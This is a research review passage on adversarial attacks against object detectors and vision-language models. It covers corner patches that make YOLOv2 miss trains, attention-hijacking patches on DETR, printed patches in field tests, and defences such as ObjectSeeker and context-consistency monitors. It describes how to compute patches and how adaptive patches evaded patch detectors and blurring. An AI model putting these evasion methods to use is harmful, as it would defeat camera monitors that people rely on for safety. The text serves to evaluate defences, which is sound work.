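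Gairola and colleagues avoided pasted edges altogether. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, used an image generator to render whole scenes containing chosen combinations of objects. They asked people to list everything they could identify, and compared the lists with the output of a classifier built on DINOv3, a recent vision model:

| | Object with no companions | Object with companions never seen beside it in COCO's training photographs |
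|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% found | 97.3% found |
| DINOv3 classifier | 98.0% found | 67.0% found |

If the generator had drawn the objects badly, people should have missed them too. As the number of companions rose from none to four, the classifier's F1 score fell from 91.3 to 88.6 with typical companions and from 92.0 to 48.0 with unusual ones. An attacker who can add several unusual objects may therefore do much more harm than the elephant did.

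The original study's small sample of 29 photographs is a more serious weakness. Testing thousands of positions does not make up for it, because all the positions in one photograph share the same scene. The 4.5% is best read as a sign that the effect is not rare, since a different set of photographs could give a noticeably different figure. Later tests are much larger. Zlotnikov and colleagues built theirs from 4,952 photographs, and Gairola and colleagues rendered 5,523 scenes.

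Detectors have also improved since 2018. The best one in the original study had an mAP of 43 on COCO, while Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't let the information slip away*, report 55.2 for YOLOv12. They argue that detectors should make more use of the background, and add background information to their own design to raise its accuracy. Detectors can therefore become more accurate on ordinary photographs without depending less on context. On real photographs, Gairola and colleagues found that models from five current families scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when objects appeared alongside unusual objects than alongside typical ones, though the two conditions also used different photographs. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

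*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) found a failure similar to the vanishing elephant in Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a user describes in words. An image generator added objects at random places in street scenes. Whether the detector missed an object depended more on the object's location than on what it was, and in some parts of a picture the detector consistently missed a robot.

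### Thresholds and training

Zlotnikov and colleagues found that lowering the score at which the monitor raises an alarm recovers only some of the missed objects, because the detector often produces no box at all. On the worst-matched backgrounds, the share of objects with any suitable box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the boxes it did produce fell by only 3.3%.

Training on altered pictures helps more. When Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 of them to the training data of a YOLO detector, it missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the kind of alteration. Gairola and colleagues pasted objects into training photographs, favouring unusual combinations. For the DINOv3 classifier, this removed a gap of 22.2 points on the generated scenes but reduced the gap on real photographs only from 5.5 to 3.9 points. Pasting objects without regard to the combination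 reduced the gap on real photographs nearly as much, to 4.1 points.

### Vision-language models and the second glance

Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* also attributes the 2018 errors to the detectors' inability to notice that a scene was confusing and look again, as people do. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise proposed a second pass that would separate the object's features from those around it. Modern vision-language models can write out reasoning before they answer, which might let them reconsider.

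Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, tested four such models. They used an image editor to add up to four objects to photographs from ImageNet-9 while keeping the original object, and people checked the edited images. Accuracy fell as the added objects grew in number or size, but the models did not reason for noticeably longer. Objects that suggested a different answer, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle, lowered accuracy the most, while objects that suited the original one lowered it little or not at all. Telling the models to focus on the original object's features reduced the errors.

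Such instructions do not always work. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models about one image and added irrelevant images beside it. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one extra image and 13.3 with five. Five plain black images lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the content of the images rather than the longer input. Telling one model, Qwen2.5-VL, which image mattered recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost. Removing the other images after it had picked the right one fully restored its accuracy.

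The researchers then traced the interference inside Qwen2.5-VL by blocking connections in its middle layers. Stopping the extra images from influencing the model's representation of the text corrected 47% of the errors they had caused and made 5% of the correct answers wrong. Stopping the images from influencing one another corrected only 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong. The irrelevant content therefore seems to affect the answer largely through the model's representation of the question, a route that the 2018 detectors did not have.

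Huynh and colleagues also retrained the model with a penalty for giving different answers with and without the extra images, in effect training it towards the robustness requirement. On tests with five extra images, the retraining raised the share of questions the model answered correctly under every ordering of the options by an average of 16 percentage points. Its performance on single images did not get worse.

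## A patch in the corner of the picture

The elephant in the living room was an ordinary picture that nobody had designed to fool a detector. Saha and colleagues instead computed an image patch for that purpose. They put the square patch in the top-left corner of each photograph, where it covered less than 6% of the picture and touched no object of the category they wanted to hide, such as trains or people. The detector, YOLOv2, then missed many objects of that category.

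### How YOLO scores a box

YOLOv2 divides the picture into a grid, and each grid cell proposes several boxes. For each box, the network estimates the probability that it contains any object at all, called the objectness. It also estimates how likely each category would be if there were an object. The score for a category is the product of the two. For trains, it is

score = *P*(object) × *P*(train | object).

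A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a train probability of 0.8 scores 0.72. An attacker who wants to hide the train can lower either factor. Saha and colleagues mostly lowered the train probability. If it falls to 0.02, the score falls to 0.018, even though the objectness is still 0.9. The detector may then give the train another label, but a monitor that looks for trains still misses it.

Both estimates draw on features whose receptive fields span the whole picture, corners included.

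### The patch objective

Let *x* be the photograph and *z* the pixels of the patch. The mask *m* is 1 inside the patch area and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The attacker looks for the patch

*z*\* = arg min over *z* of *L*( *f*(*x* ⊙ (1 − *m*) + *z* ⊙ *m*), *t* ).

Here *f* is the detector, *t* is the result the attacker wants, and *L* measures how far the detector's output is from *t*. The expression inside *f* is the altered picture, with the photograph outside the patch area and *z* inside it. To hide trains, the attacker wants a low train probability in every grid cell that matches a real train. The attack is white-box, and the patch can take any colours.

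Saha and colleagues computed two kinds of patch. A per-image patch is made for one photograph. For universal patches, they computed one patch per category from half of the photographs and tested it on the other half. The universal patch is the greater practical threat because an attacker can prepare it before knowing exactly what the camera will see.

### Why false detections at the patch did not count

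A detector's mAP falls both when it misses real objects and when it reports objects that are not there. A patch that looked like a crowd of trains could therefore lower mAP without affecting the detection of any real train, which would not show that the corner influences the rest of the picture. Saha and colleagues removed false detections at the patch before computing the score, partly for this reason and partly because they considered missed pedestrians a greater danger to a self-driving car than imaginary ones.

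For each category, they also left out photographs in which the patch would have overlapped an object of that category, though it could still cover objects of other categories. Each category therefore had its own set of test photographs, so the resulting mAP is not directly comparable with YOLOv2's published scores.

### How much the detector missed

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 object categories. The universal patches lowered mAP from 76.85 to 56.24, and the per-image patches lowered it from 76.04 to 55.42. A patch that an attacker could reuse was thus about as harmful as one made for each photograph. The damage differed greatly between categories:

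| Category | Average precision without patch | With universal patch |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79.3 | 29.7 |
| Train | 87.6 | 42.1 |
| Cat | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| Person | 75.4 | 65.2 |
| Sofa | 77.0 | 72.0 |
| Dining table | 77.4 | 77.1 |

Patch size also mattered. Universal patches that covered 1.4% of the picture lowered mAP by only 0.4 points, while those that covered 3.3% lowered it by 4.6 points and those that covered 5.8% lowered it by 20.6. *Attack Anything* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the attacker replaces the whole background with a computed pattern and leaves the objects unchanged.

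Saha and colleagues also tested street scenes from KITTI, a collection of photographs taken from a car. People and cars were almost never in the top-left corner of these scenes. The patches lowered average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. The researchers edited the patches into the image files, which is easier than making a printed patch work through a camera.

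These figures measure average precision, not the share of objects found, and may understate how many objects a monitor would miss. Saha and colleagues kept every box that scored at least 0.005, so the train with a score of 0.018 would still count as a detection, though a very low-ranked one. A monitor that raises an alarm only for scores above 0.25 would miss it.

### What the control patches imply

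Saha and colleagues compared the per-image patches with three patches that they had not computed to fool the detector:

| Patch in the corner | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 76.04 |
| Plain white | 76.33 |
| Random noise | 76.20 |
| Ordinary object, out of context | 75.93 |
| Computed for the photograph | 55.42 |

Covering the corner therefore does no harm by itself, and neither does putting something odd there. Saha and colleagues attribute the attack to "contextual reasoning", meaning that the detector judges an object partly by the objects and scene around it. A detector might have learned that trains appear with rails and rarely with sofas. If the patch worked by contradicting such associations, an out-of-context object in the corner should do some of the same damage, but putting one there lowered mAP by only 0.1 points.

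A simpler explanation is that the attack exploits the way the network's features in one part of the image depend on pixels far away. The computation finds a pattern that changes the features at a distant object as much as possible, and that pattern need not resemble anything that occurs beside trains.

However, the control with the ordinary object is a weak test, because it left about 94% of the scene intact and the researchers did not choose the object to mislead the detector. An average can also hide changes in individual pictures, such as those Rosenfeld and colleagues found by moving an object through many positions.

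Detectors seem to learn which objects usually appear in which scenes. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the whole background with a plain colour, five detectors missed 13% more objects on average. With natural scenery instead, the increase ranged from 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. The two tests used different sets of photographs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that what the background shows matters.

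Stronger evidence for the role of reach comes from DETR, a detector that uses attention. Attention lets each position in the picture collect information from every other position. The network computes a score for each pair of positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax is exponential, so one very high score can take nearly all the weight. With 625 positions, if 624 have a score of 0 and one has a score of 12, that one receives

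*e*¹² / (*e*¹² + 624) = 99.6%

of the weight, leaving almost nothing for the rest of the picture.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, computed corner patches that drew attention in this way and covered less than 0.64% of the picture. On 100 COCO photographs, the patches cut the mAP of four versions of DETR from 53–57 to 2–21. These scores exclude objects and boxes that the patch mostly covered.

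In one test, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the patch only to attract the model's attention, without using the detector's output or the objects in the picture. The detection score of one version of DETR still fell from 54.41 to 2.05. Such a patch cannot depend on knowing what usually appears beside a train, and works instead by crowding out information from the rest of the picture. YOLOv2 has no attention of this kind, so the result shows how a patch can affect distant parts of a picture in another design, but does not settle how the 2019 patches worked.

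Some newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each position collects information from only a few sampled points. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that attacks on ordinary attention do not carry over directly to these detectors, but that researchers have since built a patch attack specifically for them.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) also compared computed patches with controls, using vehicles photographed from above. It reports that the controls generally did less harm, and attributes most of the damage to the computed pattern. In edited images, patches in the area around the vehicle worked better than patches on the vehicle.

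The term "contextual reasoning" is therefore stronger than the 2019 experiments justify. They show that distant pixels can suppress a detection, but not that the detector infers anything from what those pixels depict. This matters for defence because a check for unlikely combinations of objects might catch an elephant in a living room but could overlook a patch that depicts nothing.

### The price of removing context

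Saha and colleagues tried several ways to make YOLOv2 depend less on context. The most successful was a gradient penalty during training, which discourages the network from using features outside an object's box. Let *y* be the confidence for an object in box *B*, and let *A*ᵏᵢⱼ be the strength of feature *k* at position (*i*, *j*) in an intermediate layer. The influence of that position is

*β*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ |∂*y* / ∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ|,

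which measures how much *y* would respond to small changes in the features there. The researchers added this term to the usual training objective:

penalty = − (sum of *β*ᵢⱼ inside *B*) / (sum of *β*ᵢⱼ over the whole picture).

The fraction is the share of the influence that comes from inside the box. If 70% comes from inside, the penalty is −0.7. Training lowers the penalty, which moves the share towards 100%.

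The second defence changed the training pictures. Saha and colleagues pasted an object from one photograph into another and blurred its edges, so that the surroundings became a less reliable guide. The third defence changed the network by reducing the filters in the later layers to a width of one cell, which stopped those layers from spreading information across the picture.

They also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures. This is a common defence against faint disturbances, but producing enough patches took a great deal of computing. The table shows the better of two versions.

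| Detector | mAP without patch | mAP with universal patch | Loss from patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Gradient penalty outside the box | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Out-of-context training images | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| Narrowed field of view | 59.55 | 59.57 | none |
| Adversarial training | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |

The patch had no effect on the narrowed network, but narrowing lowered the network's score on clean images by about 17 points. As a result, it did worse than the detector with the gradient penalty even when every picture contained a patch. The gradient penalty lowered the score on clean images by less than one point and removed almost half of the damage from the patch.

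Whether a defence is worth its price depends on how often attackers use patches. As a rough guide, suppose that mAP falls in proportion to the share of pictures with a patch. The gradient penalty then pays for itself once about 8% of pictures contain one, since

0.76 / (20.61 − 11.25) = 0.08.

The narrowed network beats the ordinary one only above about 84%. An operator who cares most about the pictures attackers choose to alter would accept a larger tradeoff than this average suggests.

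Losing context also explains only part of the 17-point drop. Saha and colleagues point out that narrower filters reduce the network's capacity and make large objects harder to detect, because a narrow field covers only part of them. The results by category fit this. On clean images, the narrowed network lost 34 points for sofas and 33 for trains, but only 5 for cars and 6 for bottles. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from the network's field no longer covering the whole object.

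The 11-point loss from training on out-of-context images may also be larger than necessary, because Saha and colleagues trained this detector only on the altered pictures. Nauen and colleagues and Zlotnikov and colleagues avoided such a loss by mixing altered pictures with ordinary ones, but their results don't show how well a detector trained on such a mixture would resist a computed patch.

Reach allows a patch to affect the detection of a distant object, but the size of the effect also depends on how the network was trained. The features of the detector trained on out-of-context images can reach as far across the picture as those of the ordinary YOLOv2, yet the patch lowered its score by only 5 points instead of 21. Training on ordinary photographs teaches a network to use an object's surroundings, and the patch may exploit this with a pattern that never appeared in those photographs.

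The gradient penalty measures only the effect of small changes in the features, while a patch with unrestricted colours can cause large ones. A detector can therefore have a low penalty and still respond to the patch, which may explain the remaining loss of 11 points.

Defences that leave the detector unchanged failed against patches designed to defeat them. A separate patch detector caught 98% of the attacked pictures, but only 6% once Saha and colleagues computed the patches to evade it too. Blurring the picture raised mean average precision (mAP) under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but patches computed to account for the blurring lowered it to 53.25.

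### Later defences against distant patches

Researchers have since found ways to guarantee limits on a patch's influence. *PatchGuard* (2020) protects image classifiers by using networks with small receptive fields, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features. To change the answer, the patch has to make those features abnormally strong. The defence looks for a region of abnormally strong features and masks it.

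For object detectors, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, remove the patch without having to find it:

1. They divide the picture with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, they black out one side and run an ordinary detector on the other, then do the reverse. This gives 120 masked copies.
2. They also run the detector on the complete picture and keep all the boxes it reports.
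3. They add the boxes from the masked copies that do not duplicate these, and merge any that overlap heavily with one another.

A patch in the corner can suppress an object's box in the complete picture, but it has no effect on copies where the mask covers the patch. If the detector finds the object well enough in one of those copies, the object stays in the final result, even if the patch suppressed its box in the complete picture. The detector can still use context to find objects in the complete picture, so this method is better than removing context altogether for a monitor that mainly needs to avoid false negatives.

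Xiang and colleagues proved for individual objects that no single patch of a given size could hide them, even if the attacker knew the defence completely. They counted an object as detected if a box with the right label covered any part of it. For patches that covered 1% of the picture and were more than a tenth of its height and width away from the object, the results were:

| Test set and detector | Clean average precision, undefended | Clean average precision, defended | Objects with a guarantee |
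|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9% |
| PASCAL VOC, Swin | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5% |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9% |

The researchers set the detectors to find 80% of the objects on PASCAL VOC and 60% on COCO when there was no attack. The guarantee therefore covered 58% to 85% as many objects as the detector would normally find. For patches over the object itself, it covered at most 22.5% of all objects, so distant patches are easier for this defence to handle.

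Accuracy on clean images fell by only about one point, compared with 17 for the narrowed YOLOv2. The main drawback is that the detector must run 120 more times for each picture. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, the system could still process 25 pictures a second. Two patches in different places are harder to defend against, because the defence then needs combinations of masks.

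Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) object in *ARMOR* that ObjectSeeker fails against multiple or large patches. But Xiang and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker's guarantees barely changed as a single patch far from the object grew from 1% to 10% of the picture. Size mattered mainly when the patch lay over the object.

Recent tests of defences provide little evidence about distant patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on 94,000 images, but placed the patches on the people the attacker wanted to hide. In a test with one patch, average precision for people was 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with the best alternative, NutNet, which uses a generative model to locate patches. That ranking may not hold for a patch in the corner, where ObjectSeeker's guarantees are strongest. Zheng and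 colleagues also found that attackers could bypass many defences that lack guarantees by taking those defences into account.

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that might help against distant patches. They train aerial detectors on pictures in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black, and place random patches on the objects. Because a detector might otherwise learn that anything not black is an object, they mix in ordinary pictures in a final stage of training. The defence improved detection under attack while keeping the detector's confidence on clean images above 0.90, but the attacks used only patches on car roofs. It has not been tested against patches beside the car, which were the stronger attack on edited images in the aerial study.

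## Printed patches in real scenes

Saha and colleagues edited their corner patches into image files. An attacker who faces a real camera has to print the pattern and place it in the scene, and it must still work in the camera's picture. Lee and Kolter (2019) reported in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that a printed patch in view of a webcam, away from the other objects, made the detector YOLOv3 miss nearly everything else in the scene.

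### A sheet of printer paper and a webcam

Lee and Kolter computed a patch meant to work at any position in any picture. In digital tests on COCO, it covered about 4% to 8% of each picture. It lowered mAP from 55.4 to 13.8 when they counted nearly every box, and from 40.9 to 7.2 when they counted only boxes with a score of at least 0.5, the usual setting for live video.

Part of this fall came from the patch covering some objects, not from its effect on distant ones. The patch landed at random positions, and the comparison pictures had no patch. Lee and Kolter also tested an older attack, DPatch, which lowered mAP to 39.6, and they describe it as only marginally better than a random image. Inserting any image of that size may therefore account for about 15 of the 42 points.

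DPatch looked much stronger in its original form, which lowered mAP to 9.2, but its pixel values could lie outside the range an image can contain. Most of the effect disappeared when Lee and Kolter restricted the patch to that range.

The researchers printed their own patch on ordinary paper and filmed it in natural light. It suppressed detections of moving objects too, as long as the sheet stayed still. It had less effect on distant objects. When the patch was at the side of the view, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant detections, and it still failed against objects that the detector was confident about. They did not report how many frames or scenes they tried, so the test demonstrates the attack but does not give a success rate.

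### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried Lee and Kolter's method outdoors in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The researchers, most of them at the US research organisation RAND, used a drone to film a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert, mostly from a height of 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches up to four feet wide to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, though only those on the ground were context attacks.

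They attacked four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, three of which had extra training on pictures taken from above. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a patch hid the Jeep or caused the false detections seen in edited images.

The digital results had been strong, at least by mAP. The table shows these results for the larger patch and two of the detectors. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds.

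| Detector's extra training | Measure | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from aircraft | mAP | 45 | 27 | 0 |
| Pictures from aircraft | Recall | 62 | 38 | 1 |
| Pictures from a low-flying drone | mAP | 71 | 71 | 2 |
| Pictures from a low-flying drone | Recall | 77 | 76 | 73 |

The second detector's mAP collapsed, mostly because the patch added false detections. Recall hardly changed, meaning the detector still put boxes around nearly as many real vehicles as before. The patch would therefore have been much less useful for hiding a vehicle than the drop in mAP suggests, although this measure of recall also counts boxes with low scores.

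Hartnett and colleagues checked whether they had made a mistake. When they photographed the prints close up with a phone, the detector reported objects inside the patches, so the pattern had survived printing. Patches edited into the desert footage also worked. But in a phone picture of the whole Jeep with several patches attached, the detector reported no objects inside the patches. The researchers suspect differences in scale were the main problem.

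The experiment's limits favour the defender. Hartnett and colleagues tested one attack method and mostly did not compute patches over many simulated sizes, angles and lighting conditions, a step meant to prepare them for real conditions. The one patch they computed for varying sizes did no better. The detectors were also poor and sometimes labelled the Jeep a haul truck or a building. The researchers accept that other physical attacks might work but argue that a patch is a serious threat only if it does at least as well as simple camouflage.

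### What the camera does to a pattern

The most basic difference between a file and a print is apparent size. If a sheet of width *W* faces a camera at distance *d*, its width in the picture is

*w* = *F* × *W* / *d*,

where *F* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With *F* = 1,000, a sheet 1.2 metres wide is 120 pixels wide at 10 metres but only 10 pixels wide at 120 metres. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the pixels.

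Hartnett and colleagues had a particularly large mismatch in size. They computed one patch on satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so the 160-pixel-wide patch corresponded to a square 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the print. Much smaller changes in size can matter too. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely.

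A flat printed patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide, so the detector receives a squashed version of the pattern. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and sunlight, shade and glare change the printed colours further.

Blur mixes neighbouring points, so it damages fine detail most. For example, averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels turns black and white stripes one pixel wide into uniform grey. Broad shapes survive better, so researchers often make patches smoother before printing them.

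Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, measured how fragile a patch can be even before anyone prints it. They placed the computed patch and a plain white one at the same position and compared how many objects YOLOv3 found:

success = 1 − (objects found with the computed patch) / (objects found with the white patch).

They counted negative values as zero and averaged over the pictures. If the detector finds ten objects with the white patch and four with the computed one, success is 60%. This comparison accounts for objects hidden by the patch itself, which Lee and Kolter's comparison did not.

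A patch computed for the centre of the picture and covering about 6% of it succeeded 95% of the time there. Moving it by as little as one pixel cut the rate to around 18%. A patch computed for many positions reached 73.5%, but the first prints did not make any objects vanish. Pavlitskaya and colleagues then allowed for changes in colour, size and rotation, and reported average success rates of 35.8% and 56.1% for two versions. These figures appear with the real-world tests, but they are weak evidence about prints because the paper describes runs on COCO photographs and gives no number of printed trials.

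### Patches that attract false detections

The largest set of photographs comes from patches with a different purpose. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, printed 60 patches that were meant to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed them with phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, and took 1,011 pictures. The table compares these with digital tests, using each patch against the detector it was made for:

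| Detector | Intended object reported, edited images | Intended object reported, photographs | Any false detection, edited images | Any false detection, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |

The patches filled 5% to 25% of the edited images but typically only about 2% of the photographs, so printing is not the only reason for the gap. When Faster R-CNN patches filled less than a tenth of the picture, the detector reported the intended object in 7% of edited images and 15% of photographs. Apparent size may therefore explain the whole gap for this outcome. The rate of any false detection was still lower in photographs, at 41% compared with 80% in edited images.

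These patches are decoys, so their successes provide little evidence about whether a patch can hide other objects. The same is true of the false detections that Saha and colleagues left out of their scores. Braunegg and colleagues did not label the other objects in the photographs, so their results cannot show whether any disappeared.

The photographs also show that printed patches can be easy to detect. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector on pictures with patches edited into them, and it found the printed patches with an average precision of 94 out of 100. A version trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, so bright colours and strong texture seem to make the patches detectable. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm about a patch even if it missed the object the patch was hiding. The researchers warn that an attacker with access to such a detector could probably evade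 it, or could choose colours and textures closer to those of natural scenes.

### Patches on the target

Many recent driving studies put the patch on the target, usually a traffic sign. Others do the same with everyday objects, such as the bottle used by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*. These are not context attacks, but they better measure what happens to a printed pattern as the camera moves.

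Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, stuck printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. The table gives the share of photographs in which an image classifier chose the attacker's label:

| Distance | Up to 15° from head-on | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
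| Over 3 metres | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

The patch succeeded less often beyond three metres, but the effect of angle was irregular. A steep angle made the patch useless at close range but did not reduce its success at one to three metres. The seven objects may not have been equally common in each group, which could explain part of the irregularity.

Yuan and Zhang compared the photographs with a common digital test, in which the evaluator warps the patch to fit the viewing angle and pastes it into a picture. For close, steep views, this test predicted a success rate of 59.9%, while the real rate was 0.2%. Their own method, which puts the patch into a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, came much closer overall, predicting 46.0% against a real rate of 45.3%. But it also overestimated success at longer distances. In head-on views from more than three metres, it predicted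 42.2%, while the real rate was 24.7%.

Yuan and Zhang then used reconstructions of 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes to test many more views. Patches generally worked best near the view they were computed for. In the driving scenes the effect was asymmetric, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and its viewing angle changes as it moves. Two detectors also missed the same sign from different sets of views. Success in one photograph is therefore a poor guide to success against another camera or detector.

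*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch for a stop sign that normally leaves the detector's answer unchanged. When someone puts a traffic cone next to the sign, the detector misses the sign. The attacker has to alter the sign itself to apply the patch, but after that, a change to the surroundings alone is enough to change the detector's answer.

With the cone within 5 centimetres of the sign, YOLOv5 missed the sign in 95.5% of tests. The rate fell to 51.5% at 15 to 20 centimetres, and beyond 30 centimetres the cone had almost no effect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the effect weakened with distance because the detector has limited receptive fields and because they varied the cone's position too little when they computed the patch.

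The attack also worked better at close range, with a success rate of 95.1% from 2 to 4 metres and 50.5% from 8 to 10 metres. A monitor that processes video can detect the sign in any of several frames. If frames were independent, the attack would hide the sign in five frames in a row 78% of the time at the shorter distance but only 3% at the longer one. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real chance of five misses is probably higher, but a monitor that combines frames should still be harder to fool than one that uses a single frame.

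A second version of the patch responds to coloured light. One colour makes the detector miss the sign, and another makes it report a different object. The full attack worked in 37% to 49% of tests with printed patches, compared with 72% to 86% in edited images. Jiang and colleagues think the rate was lower because the real light did not quite match the simulated colour and they could not control its strength precisely. This version is not a context attack, because light that falls on the sign changes how the sign itself looks.

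### Patterns around an untouched target

*Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) has the strongest physical results for an unaltered target. Lian, Wang and colleagues placed 18 model aircraft on printed patterns that surrounded each aircraft without covering it, and photographed them from above. Four detectors found the aircraft with average confidence between 0.90 and 1.00 when there was no pattern, but the averages fell to between 0.00 and 0.26 with patterns computed for each detector.

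Two of the detectors missed every aircraft. Faster R-CNN still found four of the 18 with confidence of at least 0.93. A pattern computed only for YOLOv5 also worked on the other three detectors, lowering their averages to between 0.03 and 0.13. The attacker therefore did not need access to the target detector.

This success is consistent with the failure in the desert because the conditions were very different. The pattern was about as large as the aircraft and touched its outline on all sides. *CBA* (2023), a longer account of the same method, notes that patches work better when they are larger and closer to the target, and calls earlier attempts with patches outside the target unstable. The method would be awkward at full scale. For an aircraft 35 metres long, a square sheet with sides of that length would cover about 1,200 square metres, and the aircraft would have to park on it in the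 right position.

The experiment also lacked an important control, because Lian and colleagues compared their pattern with two earlier patch attacks but not with an ordinary busy pattern of the same size. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that replacing the background with natural scenery was enough to make detectors miss many more objects. Some of the effect on the model aircraft may therefore have come from the unfamiliar background rather than from the way the pattern was computed.

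*The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that puts a translucent sticker on the camera's lens and leaves the target and the scene unchanged. The sticker prevented the detection of 42% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects. But the attacker has to reach the camera, and the sticker can tint the part of the picture that shows the sign. Because that alters the target's image, this is at most a borderline case of changing only the surroundings.

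The physical evidence is good for only one kind of context attack, in which a large computed pattern closely surrounds a small target. For a printed sheet well away from the target, the evidence is mainly Lee and Kolter's webcam demonstrations, which lack a success rate, and the desert ground patches, which never worked. These results show that the attack is possible at short range, but not how often it would defeat a working camera monitor. A convincing test would use full-size targets and a modern detector, place the sheet at several distances from the target, and compare how many objects the detector misses with the computed pattern and with an ordinary one.

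## Monitors that check whether a scene makes sense

Many of the defences described so far limit how much the surroundings can influence a detection. A monitor can also use the surroundings to test whether a detection is believable. If a detector reports a speed-limit sign beside a stop line and a pedestrian crossing, somebody may have tampered with a stop sign. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that raises an alarm in such cases.

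The attacks the monitor looks for are not context attacks, because they change the target itself, for example with stickers on a sign. The monitor uses the context as evidence of whether the label is right. An attacker who knows this can change the context too, until it fits the false label.

### How the check works

The system watches Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each region as an object or as background. Li and colleagues left this detector unchanged and added a second system beside it:

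1. A network links every proposed region to every other region and to the scene as a whole, and updates each region's features with information from the rest.
2. For each region, the system records a context profile, which consists of the region's original features and a description of how the information from elsewhere changed them.
3. The profile goes to an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Each category has its own auto-encoder, trained on profiles from unaltered pictures, and the detector's label determines which one the system uses.
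4. If the rebuilt profile differs too much from the original, the system raises an alarm.

A stop sign misread as a speed-limit sign therefore goes to the auto-encoder for speed-limit signs, which makes a large error because it has learned to rebuild different profiles. Background also has its own auto-encoder, so if an attack makes the detector label a person as background, the person's profile should look unusual for background.

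The profiles reflect which objects appear together, whether overlapping regions of one object agree, and how an object relates to the background and to the whole scene.

### Detection rates

Li and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region gets a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across six kinds of attack on PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs, the system scored between 0.87 and 0.99. An earlier method that ignored context scored between 0.54 and 0.78. The table gives the results for faint disturbances confined to one object or one piece of background:

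| Attack and photographs | Categories that occur together | Region features only | Full context profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| False label, PASCAL VOC | 0.675 | 0.866 | 0.938 |
| False label, COCO | 0.605 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Hidden object, PASCAL VOC | not applicable | 0.976 | 0.981 |
| Hidden object, COCO | not applicable | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Invented object, PASCAL VOC | not applicable | 0.828 | 0.869 |
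| Invented object, COCO | not applicable | 0.810 | 0.886 |

The other three attacks used simulated stickers, which the researchers edited into the image files.

Most of the system's success comes from the features of the region itself. Adding the relations between regions raised the AUC by at most 0.08, and by less than 0.01 for hidden objects. This comparison does not cleanly separate appearance from context, because the region's features have large receptive fields and so already include some information about the surroundings. But a defence that used only which categories normally occur together was weak.

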